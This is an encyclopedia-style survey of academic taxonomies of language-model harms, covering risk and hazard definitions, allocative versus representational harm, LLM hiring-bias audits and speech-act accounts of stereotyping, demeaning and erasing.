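# Academic taxonomies of risks and harms from language models

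## Harm, risk and classification: the basic terms

A taxonomy of language-model harms is an ordered set of defined categories for sorting the damage that systems such as ChatGPT do or might do. Researchers in universities, companies and civil society groups have published dozens of them since 2017. Developers use them to help decide what a model should refuse and what to test before release. The taxonomies also give regulators, journalists and the public terms for describing what has gone wrong.

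A language model is a system trained to predict text. It assigns a probability, p(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ), to each possible sequence of words or characters, and a program then draws replies, computer code or instructions for actions from that distribution. Training pushes the model to mirror the text it learns from, including its prejudices. In tests of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, the model completed analogies by pairing "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of cases. *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) cites this result as evidence of religious bias.

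An engineer looking for the cause of the GPT-3 reply would file it under training data, since books and web pages already contained the association. Someone more interested in who was hurt would file it under representational harm, here damage to the standing of Muslims as a group. If an employer's screening software had absorbed the same association and a particular applicant lost a job as a result, that would be allocative harm. Classified by intention, the reply looks like an accident, because nobody in the test meant to insult anyone, but a propagandist who asked for the same words would be engaged in malicious use, the deliberate use of a model to cause harm. The reply is also hard to classify by timing, because the association entered the model during training, appeared in the output when somebody typed a prompt, and might do its damage months later, when a reader or another piece of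 software acts on it.

All of these are reasonable ways to classify the reply. A taxonomy uses one or more of them and provides headings and definitions, so that two people have some chance of classifying the same case the same way.

### Harm, hazard and risk

Harm, in the broad sense, is a setback to the interests, standing or well-being of a person, a group or a society. Published definitions differ in detail. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) defines harms as the "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's deployment and operation. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) defines them as physical, psychological or other damage to third parties from a system's use. Taken literally, neither definition covers harm to workers who label violent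 text while a model is still in training, or harm from the electricity that training uses, although the second paper has a separate category for environmental damage.

Risk is the possibility that a harm will occur. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats it as a function of the likelihood of an event and the magnitude of the harm that would follow. Safety engineers add a third term, hazard, for the source of a possible harm. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives an example close to the GPT-3 case. The hazard is that a language model generates text whose bias disproportionately harms or benefits certain groups. The risk combines that hazard with two grades. Its severity is "critical", because the text may lead to physical or mental injury to several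 people, and its likelihood is "occasional", which means a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten. These grades place the hazard in cell 2C of a grid, where an assessor can compare it with other hazards. The 23% in the GPT-3 tests measures only how often the model produced the association under test. A risk estimate would also have to cover how often people would meet the association in ordinary use and what would happen to them if they did.

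Many published taxonomies blur these terms. *Risks vs. Harms* (Pownall and Kanayama, 2025) describes a review of a selection of them by AIAAIC, a project that collects reports of harm from AI and other automated systems. One of its examples is Microsoft's *Types of harm*, a list for product designers that has "inadequate fail-safes" in its harm column. In Microsoft's illustration, an automatic door fails to detect a wheelchair during an evacuation, and the person could be trapped if there is no accessible override button. The missing button is a hazard, and being trapped is the harm that could result. *List of Harms*, an adaptation of Microsoft's page, corrects this by listing hazards and harms in separate columns, with "inadequate testing" as a hazard and "injury" as the harm.

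Pownall and Kanayama also find that DeepMind's work on language models uses "risk" and "harm" interchangeably. The labels support this, since three of the six "risk areas" have "harms" in their names. The problem seems less serious than Microsoft's, because a reader can take "Misinformation Harms" to mean the risk of harms from misinformation. Pownall and Kanayama's own definition of risks is imprecise too. It describes them as negative impacts that "will occur", which leaves out the uncertainty that is central to NIST's definition. They also argue that talking about risk lets companies present damage already done as speculation about the future. That is plausible, but they name no company that has done it.

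Khlaaf also objects that catalogues such as DeepMind's 2021 report list possible harms without giving the probability of each or showing how it applies in a particular domain. Her objection seems right under the engineering definition of risk, which would make most "risk taxonomies" lists of hazards and harms. Such lists help testers decide where to look for problems but don't give developers a basis for deciding which to fix first.

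### Alignment, benchmarks and incident databases

Alignment is the work of making a model's behaviour match intended goals and values. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) allows for the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Khlaaf warns against treating alignment as a synonym for safety, because a system can do exactly what its makers intended and still injure someone. A model that writes a propagandist's leaflet is also doing what its user wanted. A taxonomy of harms therefore has to cover more than failures of alignment.

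A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions that researchers use to score models. StereoSet, for example, tests for stereotyped associations about race, gender, religion and profession. An incident database is a public collection of reported events in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. AIAAIC's repository holds more than 1,500 incidents and issues, and a separate project runs the AI Incident Database. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "AI incident" only for actual harm and "AI hazard" for potential harm, while AIAAIC's volunteers mark each harm in a case as either actual or potential.

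### How researchers build a taxonomy

Some taxonomies begin with expert workshops. Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind held theirs inside the company, across several disciplines, to identify risks already seen in language models and others that had not yet appeared. Unlike an archive of past events, workshops can cover events that have not happened yet, but participants can only raise what they know or can imagine. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge this limit for stereotypes, since some follow local hierarchies, such as the Hindu caste system, and outsiders may learn of them only through fieldwork or from the people affected. The team followed its workshops with a literature review, partly to check for gaps.

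Other authors reason from first principles. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) borrow fault trees, which engineers use to try to cover every way a machine can fail. They assume that AI has caused harm on the scale of a whole society, then ask a chain of yes-or-no questions. Can one group be identified as primarily accountable for the technology? Did its creators expect a major impact? Did they expect a substantial risk? Did they intend harm? Were they acting for a state? Each "no" ends the chain in a different category, and a "yes" to the last question leads to a sixth.

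Every case of societal harm must logically fall into one of Critch and Russell's categories, but that doesn't guarantee that the categories are informative. As they point out, one could also divide all harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month. Readers can learn a good deal about responsibility from their categories, but rather little about victims. For example, "willful indifference" covers pollution, mental illness, misinformation and injustice.

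For their literature review, Shelby and colleagues found 85 articles in a computing database, added 125 items by following citations and searching the output of other organisations, and discarded 38, which left 172. A review on this scale covers far more than one team's workshop, but it is best at finding harms that already have names. Shelby and colleagues included "allocative harm" and "representational harm" in their search phrases because those terms had dominated the field since 2017, and both became main headings of their taxonomy. Reviews also build on one another. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a later and larger synthesis, includes three DeepMind papers with Weidinger as first author among its sources, so a count of how often a category recurs in the literature partly reflects the habits of one group.

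Second-hand summaries add errors of their own. Ai2's *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, a catalogue of 26 schemes, credits Critch and Russell with dividing harms into those to people, organisations and systems. That division comes from a NIST diagram that Critch and Russell reproduced and annotated in their introduction.

A taxonomy can also start from incident records and derive its categories from them. Abercrombie and colleagues developed AIAAIC's taxonomy this way, while also drawing on earlier schemes, and tested draft definitions by having volunteers apply them to real cases. This method keeps a taxonomy close to things that have happened to people, but it misses whatever nobody reported, which they acknowledge may be a lot. Companies have little incentive to publicise their own failures, and members of the public often don't report harm. The records also rely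 largely on press coverage, court papers and research, so they favour dramatic cases over slow or diffuse ones.

Researchers can also ask users directly. Users may report distress or humiliation that would never make the news, but they can only report harms they notice. A job applicant who does not know that a model marked them down cannot report it. NIST also notes that the people a system harms are not always its users.

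### What categories do to attention

The choice among these methods matters because categories influence the people who use them. Bowker and Star (1999) argue in *Sorting Things Out* that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They consider this inescapable and, for that reason, an ethical choice. Shelby and colleagues make the same point about harm taxonomies, which can draw action towards some issues at the expense of others.

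Abercrombie and colleagues compared their taxonomy with eight others and marked which kinds of harm each one addresses. Eight of the nine cover psychological harm, but only four cover environmental damage. Critch and Russell's paper names pollution and the depletion of resources, but the comparison doesn't mark their scheme as addressing the environment, presumably because these harms sit inside a category about the state of mind of a system's creators. Someone who read only the headings would not think to look for them there.

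### The lists of 2021

Several papers in 2021 described risks of language models before a full taxonomy existed. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues wrote about the environmental cost of training ever larger models and about the norms these models absorb and fix in place, including those in phrases like "woman doctor", which imply that a doctor is otherwise a man. Bommasani and colleagues surveyed the opportunities and risks of foundation models, their term for large models that other developers adapt to many tasks. Abercrombie and colleagues call that survey very detailed but note that it does not attempt a comprehensive taxonomy. Tamkin and colleagues reported on interdisciplinary discussions of the risks and benefits of large models. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton and colleagues outlined risks from language systems that behave in ways their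 designers did not intend. Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind refer readers to that paper for longer-term concerns about highly advanced AI. They judged that none of this earlier work was a comprehensive taxonomy, and set out to supply one.

The first thing to establish about any later taxonomy is what it sorts, because the term covers very different lists. In Ai2's catalogue, some taxonomies sort topics of conversation, such as weapons or self-harm. Others sort qualities of a model, such as robustness, and one sorts dangerous capabilities, from deception to long-horizon planning. The next thing to establish is where the categories came from and what those sources left out. The last is who has used the taxonomy, because when a developer turns it into a training rule or a filter, its omissions affect what a model will write.

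## Allocative and representational harms

The terms "allocative harm" and "representational harm", which Shelby and colleagues used in their literature search, come from *The Problem With Bias*, a 2017 paper about bias in machine learning. Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach presented it that October at *Measure, Model, Mix*, a SIGCIS conference on the history of computing. Crawford, a Microsoft researcher and co-founder of the AI Now Institute, then presented the idea to computer scientists in a keynote at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

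The abstract of Kate Crawford's keynote, *The Trouble with Bias*, notes that disciplines define bias differently. In machine learning, the word usually meant a statistical error, such as a sample with too few people from some group. Crawford wanted her audience to consider effects on different groups of people as well, and she distinguished allocative from representational harm. Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias* reports her examples. A bank whose software keeps refusing mortgages to women does allocative harm. Google Photos did representational harm when it labelled Black people as gorillas, which insulted them without denying them a loan or job.

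### What fairness research measured until then

Most fairness research at the time concerned systems that make a decision about a person, such as whether to grant a loan or release a defendant before trial. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Report 2018* (2018) describes three main families of measures. Suppose a bank's software gives each applicant a score S and then approves or refuses a loan. Let Y = 1 mean that the applicant would repay, and let A stand for the applicant's group. Anti-classification requires that the decision not depend on A, so two applicants who differ only in race must get the same answer. Classification parity requires equal error rates. For creditworthy people whom the bank turns down, that means

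P(refused | Y = 1, A = a) = P(refused | Y = 1, A = b)

for any two groups a and b. Calibration requires that a given score carry the same information for everyone:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b).

Except in highly constrained cases, no system can satisfy both calibration and classification parity, so a developer has to choose between them.

All these measures need a decision about a person, and the last two also need a fact about that person, such as repayment, to check the decision against. Search results usually involve neither. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) cites earlier findings that image searches for "doctor" returned more men than women, and that searches for "Black girls" returned pornographic websites while searches for "white girls" did not. A translation program that turns a gender-neutral pronoun into "he" for doctors and "she"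 for nurses also makes no decision about any particular doctor or nurse.

A count of the men and women in the results has to be compared with a standard, which might be the present share of women among doctors or might be half. In the keynote, Crawford asked whose idea of neutrality lies behind attempts to correct such results. Generated text adds another difficulty, because a problem may not be visible in a single output. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "he was a doctor", which is harmless by itself and becomes a problem only if a model makes its doctors male more often than not over many outputs.

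### The two definitions

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) defines both terms for language systems. Allocative harm, which the paper calls "allocational", arises when an automated system distributes resources such as credit, or opportunities such as jobs, unfairly to different social groups. Representational harm arises when a system portrays some groups less favourably than others, demeans them, or fails to recognise that they exist. Crawford's definition of allocative harm, as Gizmodo quotes it, lacks the word "unfairly" and covers any system that "allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource". Taken literally, that would include a bank that rightly refuses a loan to someone who cannot repay it.

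Allocative harm reduces people's access to something they could use. Representational harm worsens how others regard a group, and sometimes how its members regard themselves. *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) distinguishes the two by how they can be repaired. Redistributing resources can repair an allocative harm, but it cannot by itself repair a representational one, which arises from social and political relations between people.

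Allocative harms also tend to occur faster than representational harms. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) describes allocative harms as transactional and representational harms as long-term processes that affect beliefs and attitudes. But a slur can hurt its reader immediately, and an unfair score may have no effect until a human reviewer acts on it.

Allocative harm is easier to measure than representational harm, at least in principle, and the AI Now Institute gives this as one reason engineers had focused mostly on it. A researcher with access to a bank's records can count loan refusals by group. Measuring representational harm takes more than counting portrayals, because the damage depends on what readers come to believe, which requires experiments on people to find out.

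### From portrayal to lost opportunities

Crawford illustrated the link between the two harms with research by Latanya Sweeney, who reported in 2013 that Google searches for names common among Black Americans brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. The advertisements associate Black people with crime, which is a representational harm. If an employer looks up an applicant, sees such an advertisement and drops the application, the applicant also suffers an allocative harm.

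There is experimental evidence for a chain of this kind. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that women look younger than men across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, although US Census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men. In a preregistered experiment with 459 participants, looking up images of occupations on Google strengthened participants' age-related gender bias in both their beliefs and their hiring preferences. The experiment measured stated preferences, so it does not show that anyone lost a job as a result.

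According to *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018), Crawford went further and argued that biases that cause representational harm are at the root of all allocative harm. That seems too strong. In Boston, civil rights groups opposed an algorithm's plan for school start times because parents of colour and poorer parents often have jobs with inflexible hours. The plan would have put an unequal burden on those parents, even if nobody had portrayed them badly. Crawford could answer that overlooking a group is itself a failure of representation, but that reading is so broad that it makes her claim true more or less by definition.

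Allocative harms can also lead to representational harms. Blodgett and colleagues retell a story about an employee who worked on speech recognition for Siri, Apple's voice assistant. He asked why the team was working on Australian, Singaporean and Indian English but not African American English, and his boss replied that Apple's products were for the premium market. Blodgett and colleagues point out that many speakers of African American English fall outside that market because institutions have long denied them the chance to build wealth. In this case, an unequal distribution of money led to a product that ignored a group's way of speaking.

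Representational harm matters even when nobody loses a resource. Crawford said that stereotypes of Black criminality are a problem even outside hiring, because they affect how society understands Black people. Blodgett and colleagues support this with research on language. Names for groups convey beliefs about those groups, and beliefs about a dialect easily become beliefs about its speakers. Software that rates tweets in African American English as more offensive than other tweets therefore repeats an old judgement that the dialect is bad English.

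Blodgett and colleagues mention that speakers of the dialect face penalties in schools, housing and courts. Those penalties come from the attitudes of many people over many years, so a researcher who counts only a system's decisions would never trace them back to its portrayals. A sceptic could reply that much of this argument is still about consequences, and that representational harm is perhaps an indirect form of allocative harm. But if damage to a person's standing is itself a harm, then public contempt is already a harm, whatever happens later.

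### A language model that screens job applicants

A hiring system can do both kinds of harm, and recent audits make it possible to separate them. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted a method economists use to audit human employers. They created four pairs of fictitious candidates for each of about 6,000 entry-level US job advertisements. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Fourteen language models, each told to act as a hiring manager, answered "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a telephone interview.

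Each model judged 24,024 pairs. In most of them both candidates got the same answer, so the evidence lies in the pairs that split. With GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, only the White-named candidate got a "yes" in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap in interview rates is therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 ≈ 2.12 percentage points

in favour of White names. If names had made no difference, the 1,396 split pairs should have divided about evenly. McNemar's test, which compares the two counts, gives

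(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186,

where anything above about 3.8 is significant at the 5% level. In an earlier field experiment with 108 large American companies, human recruiters and their systems had favoured White names by 1.6 points.

The thirteen models from 2024 onwards showed either no significant gap or one in favour of Black names. The largest was 3.01 points, for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, while GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, and most later models favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in alignment training caused the reversal. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and the audit included only one model from before 2024.

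The allocative harm here is the lost interview. Definitions differ on whether the later gaps are also allocative harms. Gao and colleagues hold that a screener that favours either group violates equal treatment. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) instead ties allocative harms to harmful social hierarchies, which a system puts into practice when it distributes opportunities. Under that definition, favouring Black names is harder to classify because it runs against the existing hierarchy.

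This audit provides little evidence about representational harm because a one-word answer doesn't portray anyone. Studying that harm requires a model that writes longer text. Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT produce résumés for 54 occupations using 16 female and 16 male names, about 17,300 for each gender according to Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*. The women in these résumés had less work experience and were younger, by 1.6 years according to Walsh's account for the University of California. This distorted picture of working women is a representational harm even before anyone applies for a job. ChatGPT then scored the résumés from 1 to 100 and rated older men more highly. If an employer interviewed candidates in order of score, the difference would cause allocative harm. Some of the difference may reflect the shorter careers described in the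 women's résumés, in which case the representational harm would help cause the allocative harm.

A model can also portray an applicant in an intermediate step of hiring, when it summarises a résumé for another model or a recruiter. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) used four models to generate 982,656 such summaries, changing only the applicant's name. Each summary had three factual sentences and one that assessed the applicant's fit for the job. The facts stayed largely the same, but the assessments varied slightly with the name, mostly in a minority of extreme cases. In a simulation, this variation made later hiring decisions unstable, though no group was consistently disadvantaged. An applicant could therefore miss an interview because of her name even if people with similar names did no worse on average. Crawford's wording covers this case because the system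 has withheld an opportunity, but Blodgett and colleagues' definition of allocational harm does not, because it compares social groups.

The 2.12 points reported by Gao and colleagues are best read as a finding about one model with one prompt and one kind of answer, since other studies suggest that such results depend on how the test is done. An employer who asks the same model to rank a shortlist would need a separate test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran compared applications for jobs, loans and medical triage that differed only by name. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), none of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and the choice between rating and ranking applicants had effects about as large as those of demographic group. The same review describes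 a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for one group, such as a name or a dialect, changed models' responses in ways that only partly overlapped. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment that found lower scores for Black men's names, contrary to the general pattern in Gao and colleagues' results.

### The 2020 survey of research on "bias"

Such audits were rare when Blodgett and colleagues reviewed research on bias in language technology. They searched the main archive of computational linguistics for papers available before May 2020 that mentioned "bias" or "fairness", followed citations to and from those papers, and checked other conferences. They found 146 papers about written text. For each one, they recorded the harm stated as its motivation and, separately, the harm its technique measured or reduced.

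| Category | Papers giving it as motivation | Papers with a technique for it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocational harm | 30 | 4 |
| Representational harm: stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Representational harm: other kinds | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |
| Surveys and frameworks | 20 | 20 |

A paper could fall into several categories, so the columns add up to more than 146. "Questionable correlations" are links between a system's behaviour and features of language typical of a particular group.

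The widest gap is in the first row, where thirty papers cited unfair allocation as a motivation but only four offered a way to measure or reduce it. Many of the others studied embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language system. The researchers often reasoned that because embeddings contain stereotypes and other software uses embeddings, people might lose jobs. They then measured the stereotypes but did not test the effect on jobs. One likely reason is that anyone can download a set of embeddings, while few academics can see an employer's records.

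Blodgett and colleagues also found that 32% of the papers gave no apparent moral reason for the work and often addressed only a system's performance. The coding involves judgement, and two of the four coders, Barocas and Wallach, had helped to invent the distinction they were applying. Still, a few doubtful cases could not explain the difference between 30 and 4.

To address these gaps, Blodgett and colleagues recommend that researchers draw on work outside computing about language and social hierarchy, and treat representational harms as harmful in their own right. They also ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. Researchers studying software that detects offensive tweets would then have to say whether they are concerned about writers whose posts disappear, readers who learn to look down on a dialect, or both. Blodgett and colleagues also want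 researchers to study how affected communities use language, and to question the power that technologists have over those communities, including the power to decide that a system should exist.

### Why Rauh and colleagues added capability fairness

Rauh and colleagues, at DeepMind, found a similar gap in the benchmarks for language models. Of the 17 they classified, ten measured representational harm and none directly measured allocative harm. A benchmark usually tests a model before anyone has built it into a product for hiring or lending, so there are no hiring or lending decisions to measure.

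They therefore added a third category, capability fairness, which a model satisfies when it performs equally well across groups or when any difference is justified. A model does not satisfy it if, without justification, it answers questions about one group less accurately than questions about another. Seven of the 17 benchmarks measure something similar. Other authors call a similar idea quality-of-service harm. Blodgett and colleagues had counted differences in performance as representational harm, but a separate category seems better because a model can misunderstand speakers of a dialect without portraying them in any way.

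The connection to actual harm is weaker. Rauh and colleagues say only that one might expect differences in performance to lead to harm later, which is close to an assumption that Blodgett and colleagues had criticised two years earlier. A model that answers questions from one group five percentage points less accurately could cause a few lost quiz games or a series of wrong medical decisions, and the benchmark score would be the same in both cases.

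### Harms that fit neither category

Many of the harms people fear from language models are neither allocative nor representational. A model might reveal someone's home address, help a swindler write convincing emails, or give every user the same false advice about a medicine. Fraud is not an allocative harm, even though it moves money, because the swindler takes the money and no system has distributed it unfairly between groups. Rauh and colleagues had this problem with TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models give false answers, and marked it as not applicable in their column for representation, allocation and capability.

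This would be a decisive objection to a general taxonomy of harm, but Barocas and his co-authors were writing about bias, as the titles of the paper and the keynote show. Rauh and colleagues likewise present the distinction as one between fairness-related harms. A developer who planned safety tests around these two headings alone would miss privacy and fraud, but the distinction remains useful within a broader list. Rauh and colleagues suggest asking whether a model is more untruthful about some groups than about others, which would make false information partly a question of fairness.

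*Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) raises a different objection, that the two categories don't cover even all the harms connected with stereotypes. AI systems can also affect which futures people imagine for themselves, and the paper calls this kind of damage aspirational harm. For example, a girl might use an image generator that nearly always draws computer scientists as men, and never think of becoming one. Nobody has refused her anything, and other people may think no less of women than before. A broad definition of representational harm could include her case, since a portrayal caused it, but a definition limited to how others regard a group would not.

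## How representational harm is subdivided and measured

Anyone testing a chatbot for representational harm has to decide what to count. Blodgett and colleagues' definition covers unfavourable portrayals, contempt and the failure to recognise a group at all, which a test for insults will not detect. Shelby and colleagues found 14 kinds of representational harm when they coded their literature review.

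The breadth of the term causes problems for people who try to measure these harms. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* reports interviews with 12 people who evaluate systems built on language models. They often could not use the public datasets and metrics for representational harm, either because the tools did not meaningfully measure what they wanted to know or because of practical or institutional obstacles.

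### Six types from image tagging

One common way to divide representational harm comes from research on image tagging, in which software attaches words such as "dog" or "street" to a photograph. Jared Katzman, Angelina Wang and colleagues set it out in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*. People often read the tags directly, for instance as descriptions for blind users, so the choice of tags affects what readers consider important in a picture. Shelby and colleagues later adopted six types from a 2021 workshop version of the paper and applied them to algorithmic systems in general. The language-model cases below are hypothetical.

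| Type | Meaning | In image tagging | In a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Applying overgeneralised beliefs about a group | "Nurse" on photos of female doctors | Ten stories about nurses, all of them women |
| Demeaning | Presenting a group as less worthy of respect | "Costume" on a religious group's wedding clothes | An answer that calls a religion's wedding rites silly |
| Erasing | Failing to recognise a group or things tied to its identity | No tag for a menorah, though Christian objects have tags | A list of the world's religious holidays with only Christian ones |
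| Alienating | Ignoring the relevance of group membership | "People", "walking" and "street" on a photo of suffragists marching | A summary of the suffragists' arrests that omits their demand for the vote |
| Denying self-identification | Assigning people to a group without their involvement | "Woman" on a photo of a non-binary person | "He" throughout a reference for someone who gave no gender |
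| Reifying | Treating social categories as natural and fixed | Gender tags based on appearance, with only two options | Advice on how to tell someone's race from their face |

The number of types varies from paper to paper. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) used five types, not including alienating. Katzman and colleagues' 2023 version has four, and the photograph of the suffragists is now classified as erasing. Little is lost by leaving out alienating, since Shelby and colleagues found no other work in their review that described it.

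Katzman and colleagues also took the denial of self-identification off the list. They reserve "representational harm" for damage to the standing of a whole group, and regard a wrong label as a harm to the person who receives it. Repeated mislabelling can still lead to all four remaining types, and to allocative harm.

*The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) applies several of the types to generative AI and language models and briefly defines each. It describes erasing as a more extreme form of stereotyping. That seems wrong for text, because a model can leave a group out without attributing any trait to it.

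Stereotyping and demeaning carry over to text fairly well, because a reader can often point to the offending words. Erasing is harder to identify in text. A tester can look at a photograph of a menorah and see which tag is missing, but most generated text has no photograph to compare it with, and nearly every paragraph leaves out nearly every group. Wang, Barocas and colleagues ran into this problem with single-sentence image captions. They could find a demeaning word by reading the caption alone, but to show that a caption had left somebody out, they had to compare it with something else, such as a caption a person had written for the same image. A tester can make a similar comparison for a summary or a translation, but not for a story that a model has invented.

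The types that concern classification also fit text badly. An image tagger infers a person's gender from appearance, whereas a chatbot can use what the user has told it, and the user can correct a mistake. Reifying a social category, which means treating it as natural, is even harder to identify in text. A tagger with only two gender tags is clear evidence of reifying, but any sentence containing the word "women" relies on a social category. A tester would need a rule for when using a category becomes reifying it, and a taxonomy written for image tags doesn't include one.

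Even for images, no type has a test of its own. Katzman and colleagues group the existing measurements into five approaches, and each can measure every type. For stereotyping, a researcher could:

- look for loaded tags such as "girly";
- check whether men get more tags about professions and women more about appearance;
- compare how accurately the system applies "doctor" to men and to other people;
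- swap the person in otherwise similar photographs of chief executives and see whether the tags change;
- inspect which part of the picture the system relied on when it mistook a woman for a man.

The hiring audits that changed only the applicant's name used the fourth approach, with text instead of photographs. Katzman and colleagues ask researchers to state which harm they have in mind, because the measurement does not reveal it.

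Reducing one type of representational harm can make another worse. Deleting every tag for a social group stops a system from reifying the group, but also erases it. Giving Black and white football players the same mix of tags may remove a stereotype while denying that race affects a player's life. Katzman and colleagues suggest that the right choice depends partly on how the system is used. Developers of a social media site might drop a tag that could insult people, while developers of a tool that describes images to blind users might keep it because they consider omission worse.

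### What a sentence does and what follows from it

"Stereotyping" can refer to what a system writes or to what happens to people as a result. Emily Corvi, Hannah Washington and colleagues at Microsoft Research separate the two meanings in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025). Speech act theory comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who argued in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that people do things by speaking.

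Suppose somebody at dinner asks, "Can you pass the salt?" The locution is the sequence of words. The illocutionary act is the request the speaker makes by saying them. The illocutionary effect is the immediate consequence, which is that the listener has been asked for something. A perlocutionary effect is whatever happens in the world as a result. The listener may pass the salt, pass the pepper or pour the salt on the floor. An English speaker can recognise the request from the words and the setting, but cannot tell from the sentence which of these will happen.

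Many accounts of speech acts depend on the speaker's intentions. Corvi and colleagues do not want to attribute intentions to a language model, so they rely on how a human reader would interpret its output. If someone asks for the salt, the request corresponds to the model's behaviour, and what happens to the salt corresponds to the harm. A representational harm occurs when an output entrenches a harmful social hierarchy, which gives some people or groups more power, status or opportunities than others.

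An output entrenches a social hierarchy only if it brings the hierarchy to mind and also presents the ranking as right, offers a reason for it, encourages people to act on it or attempts to change it. A question about where the local gay community meets, for example, mentions a group and brings a hierarchy to mind, but does not entrench it.

Corvi and colleagues name three types of act that do this:

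- **Stereotyping** presents the members of a group as alike and as different from outsiders, and treats some trait as a sign of genuine membership. Their example is "Gay men are not very masculine", from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated sentences. Flattering and neutral generalisations count too.
- **Demeaning** lowers a group by setting it apart, but does not make any trait a sign of membership. A claim that some group is "riddled with disease" is an example.
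- **Erasing** makes a hierarchy look simpler or more uniform than it is, for instance by suggesting that two groups are basically the same.

They divide these types into 36 more specific patterns: four for stereotyping, 20 for demeaning and 12 for erasing. The demeaning patterns stigmatise a group, present it as alien, reduce it to a few features or dehumanise it. Some erasing patterns ignore differences in what groups need or have suffered, while others deny that a group exists or shut it out. The patterns include commands and threats as well as statements, so a test limited to false or insulting claims about a group could miss an instruction to avoid its members.

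Some of the patterns are contentious. Praising a group as "so brave in the face of so much adversity" counts as demeaning, because it reduces people to one admirable trait. Saying a group should not get special treatment counts as erasing. Many people hold that view because they believe in equal treatment, so an evaluator who adopts the whole list takes a side in a political argument.

In a case study, Corvi and colleagues use their framework to sort earlier taxonomies. Of the harms Katzman and colleagues list, they classify stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as acts, and reifying and denying self-identification as illocutionary effects, which come about simply because an act is performed. Katzman and colleagues had argued that denying self-identification can cause the other harms, but Corvi and colleagues argue that it results from acts that describe people as members of groups.

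They also sort the harms listed in Su Lin Blodgett's 2021 doctoral thesis. They classify alienation as a pattern of erasing, and reduced participation in public debate as a perlocutionary effect. Researchers could not measure that effect from a model's outputs alone and would probably have to observe people over time.

The case study clarifies definitions but does not test whether annotators can use them. Corvi and colleagues expect their categories to increase agreement between annotators. They support this by rereading six examples from FairPrism, a dataset of 5,000 English prompts and AI replies that people had marked for stereotyping and demeaning. In FairPrism, "Sally is terrible at math" counts as a milder case of stereotyping than "Women are terrible at math". Corvi and colleagues exclude the sentence about Sally from fairness-related harms because it concerns one individual, who may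 be bad at mathematics and may not be a woman.

That is sensible for a single sentence, but a model that wrote that sentence far more often about Sally than about Sam would still stereotype women. The same problem arises with Rauh and colleagues' example, "he was a doctor". Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers particular acts and does not compare distributions of outputs.

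### Where the harm lies

Researchers also disagree about whether the harm lies in the content, in what people do or in what they think and feel. *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms* (2023) takes the first view, defining representational harms as the systematic association of marginalised groups with negative perceptions and stereotypes in a language model. This definition makes measurement easier because researchers need to examine only the model, but it leaves open whether the associations have hurt anyone.

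Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, object that most definitions rely on observable behaviour towards a group, such as derogatory language, discrimination or violence. They see representational harm as a change in people's beliefs, attention or feelings that may injure someone, and treat such behaviour as evidence of it. For example, an algorithm might rate an applicant as a credit risk but still approve the loan. The applicant loses no money or opportunity, but may come to think less of herself.

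They give two main reasons for looking beyond behaviour and content. First, people reason about what they read and compare it with their own experience, rather than simply absorbing it. Second, a negative association may be accurate and even useful. For example, a model that associates less education with lower creditworthiness may be describing the economy correctly, which could help a government design fairer access to credit.

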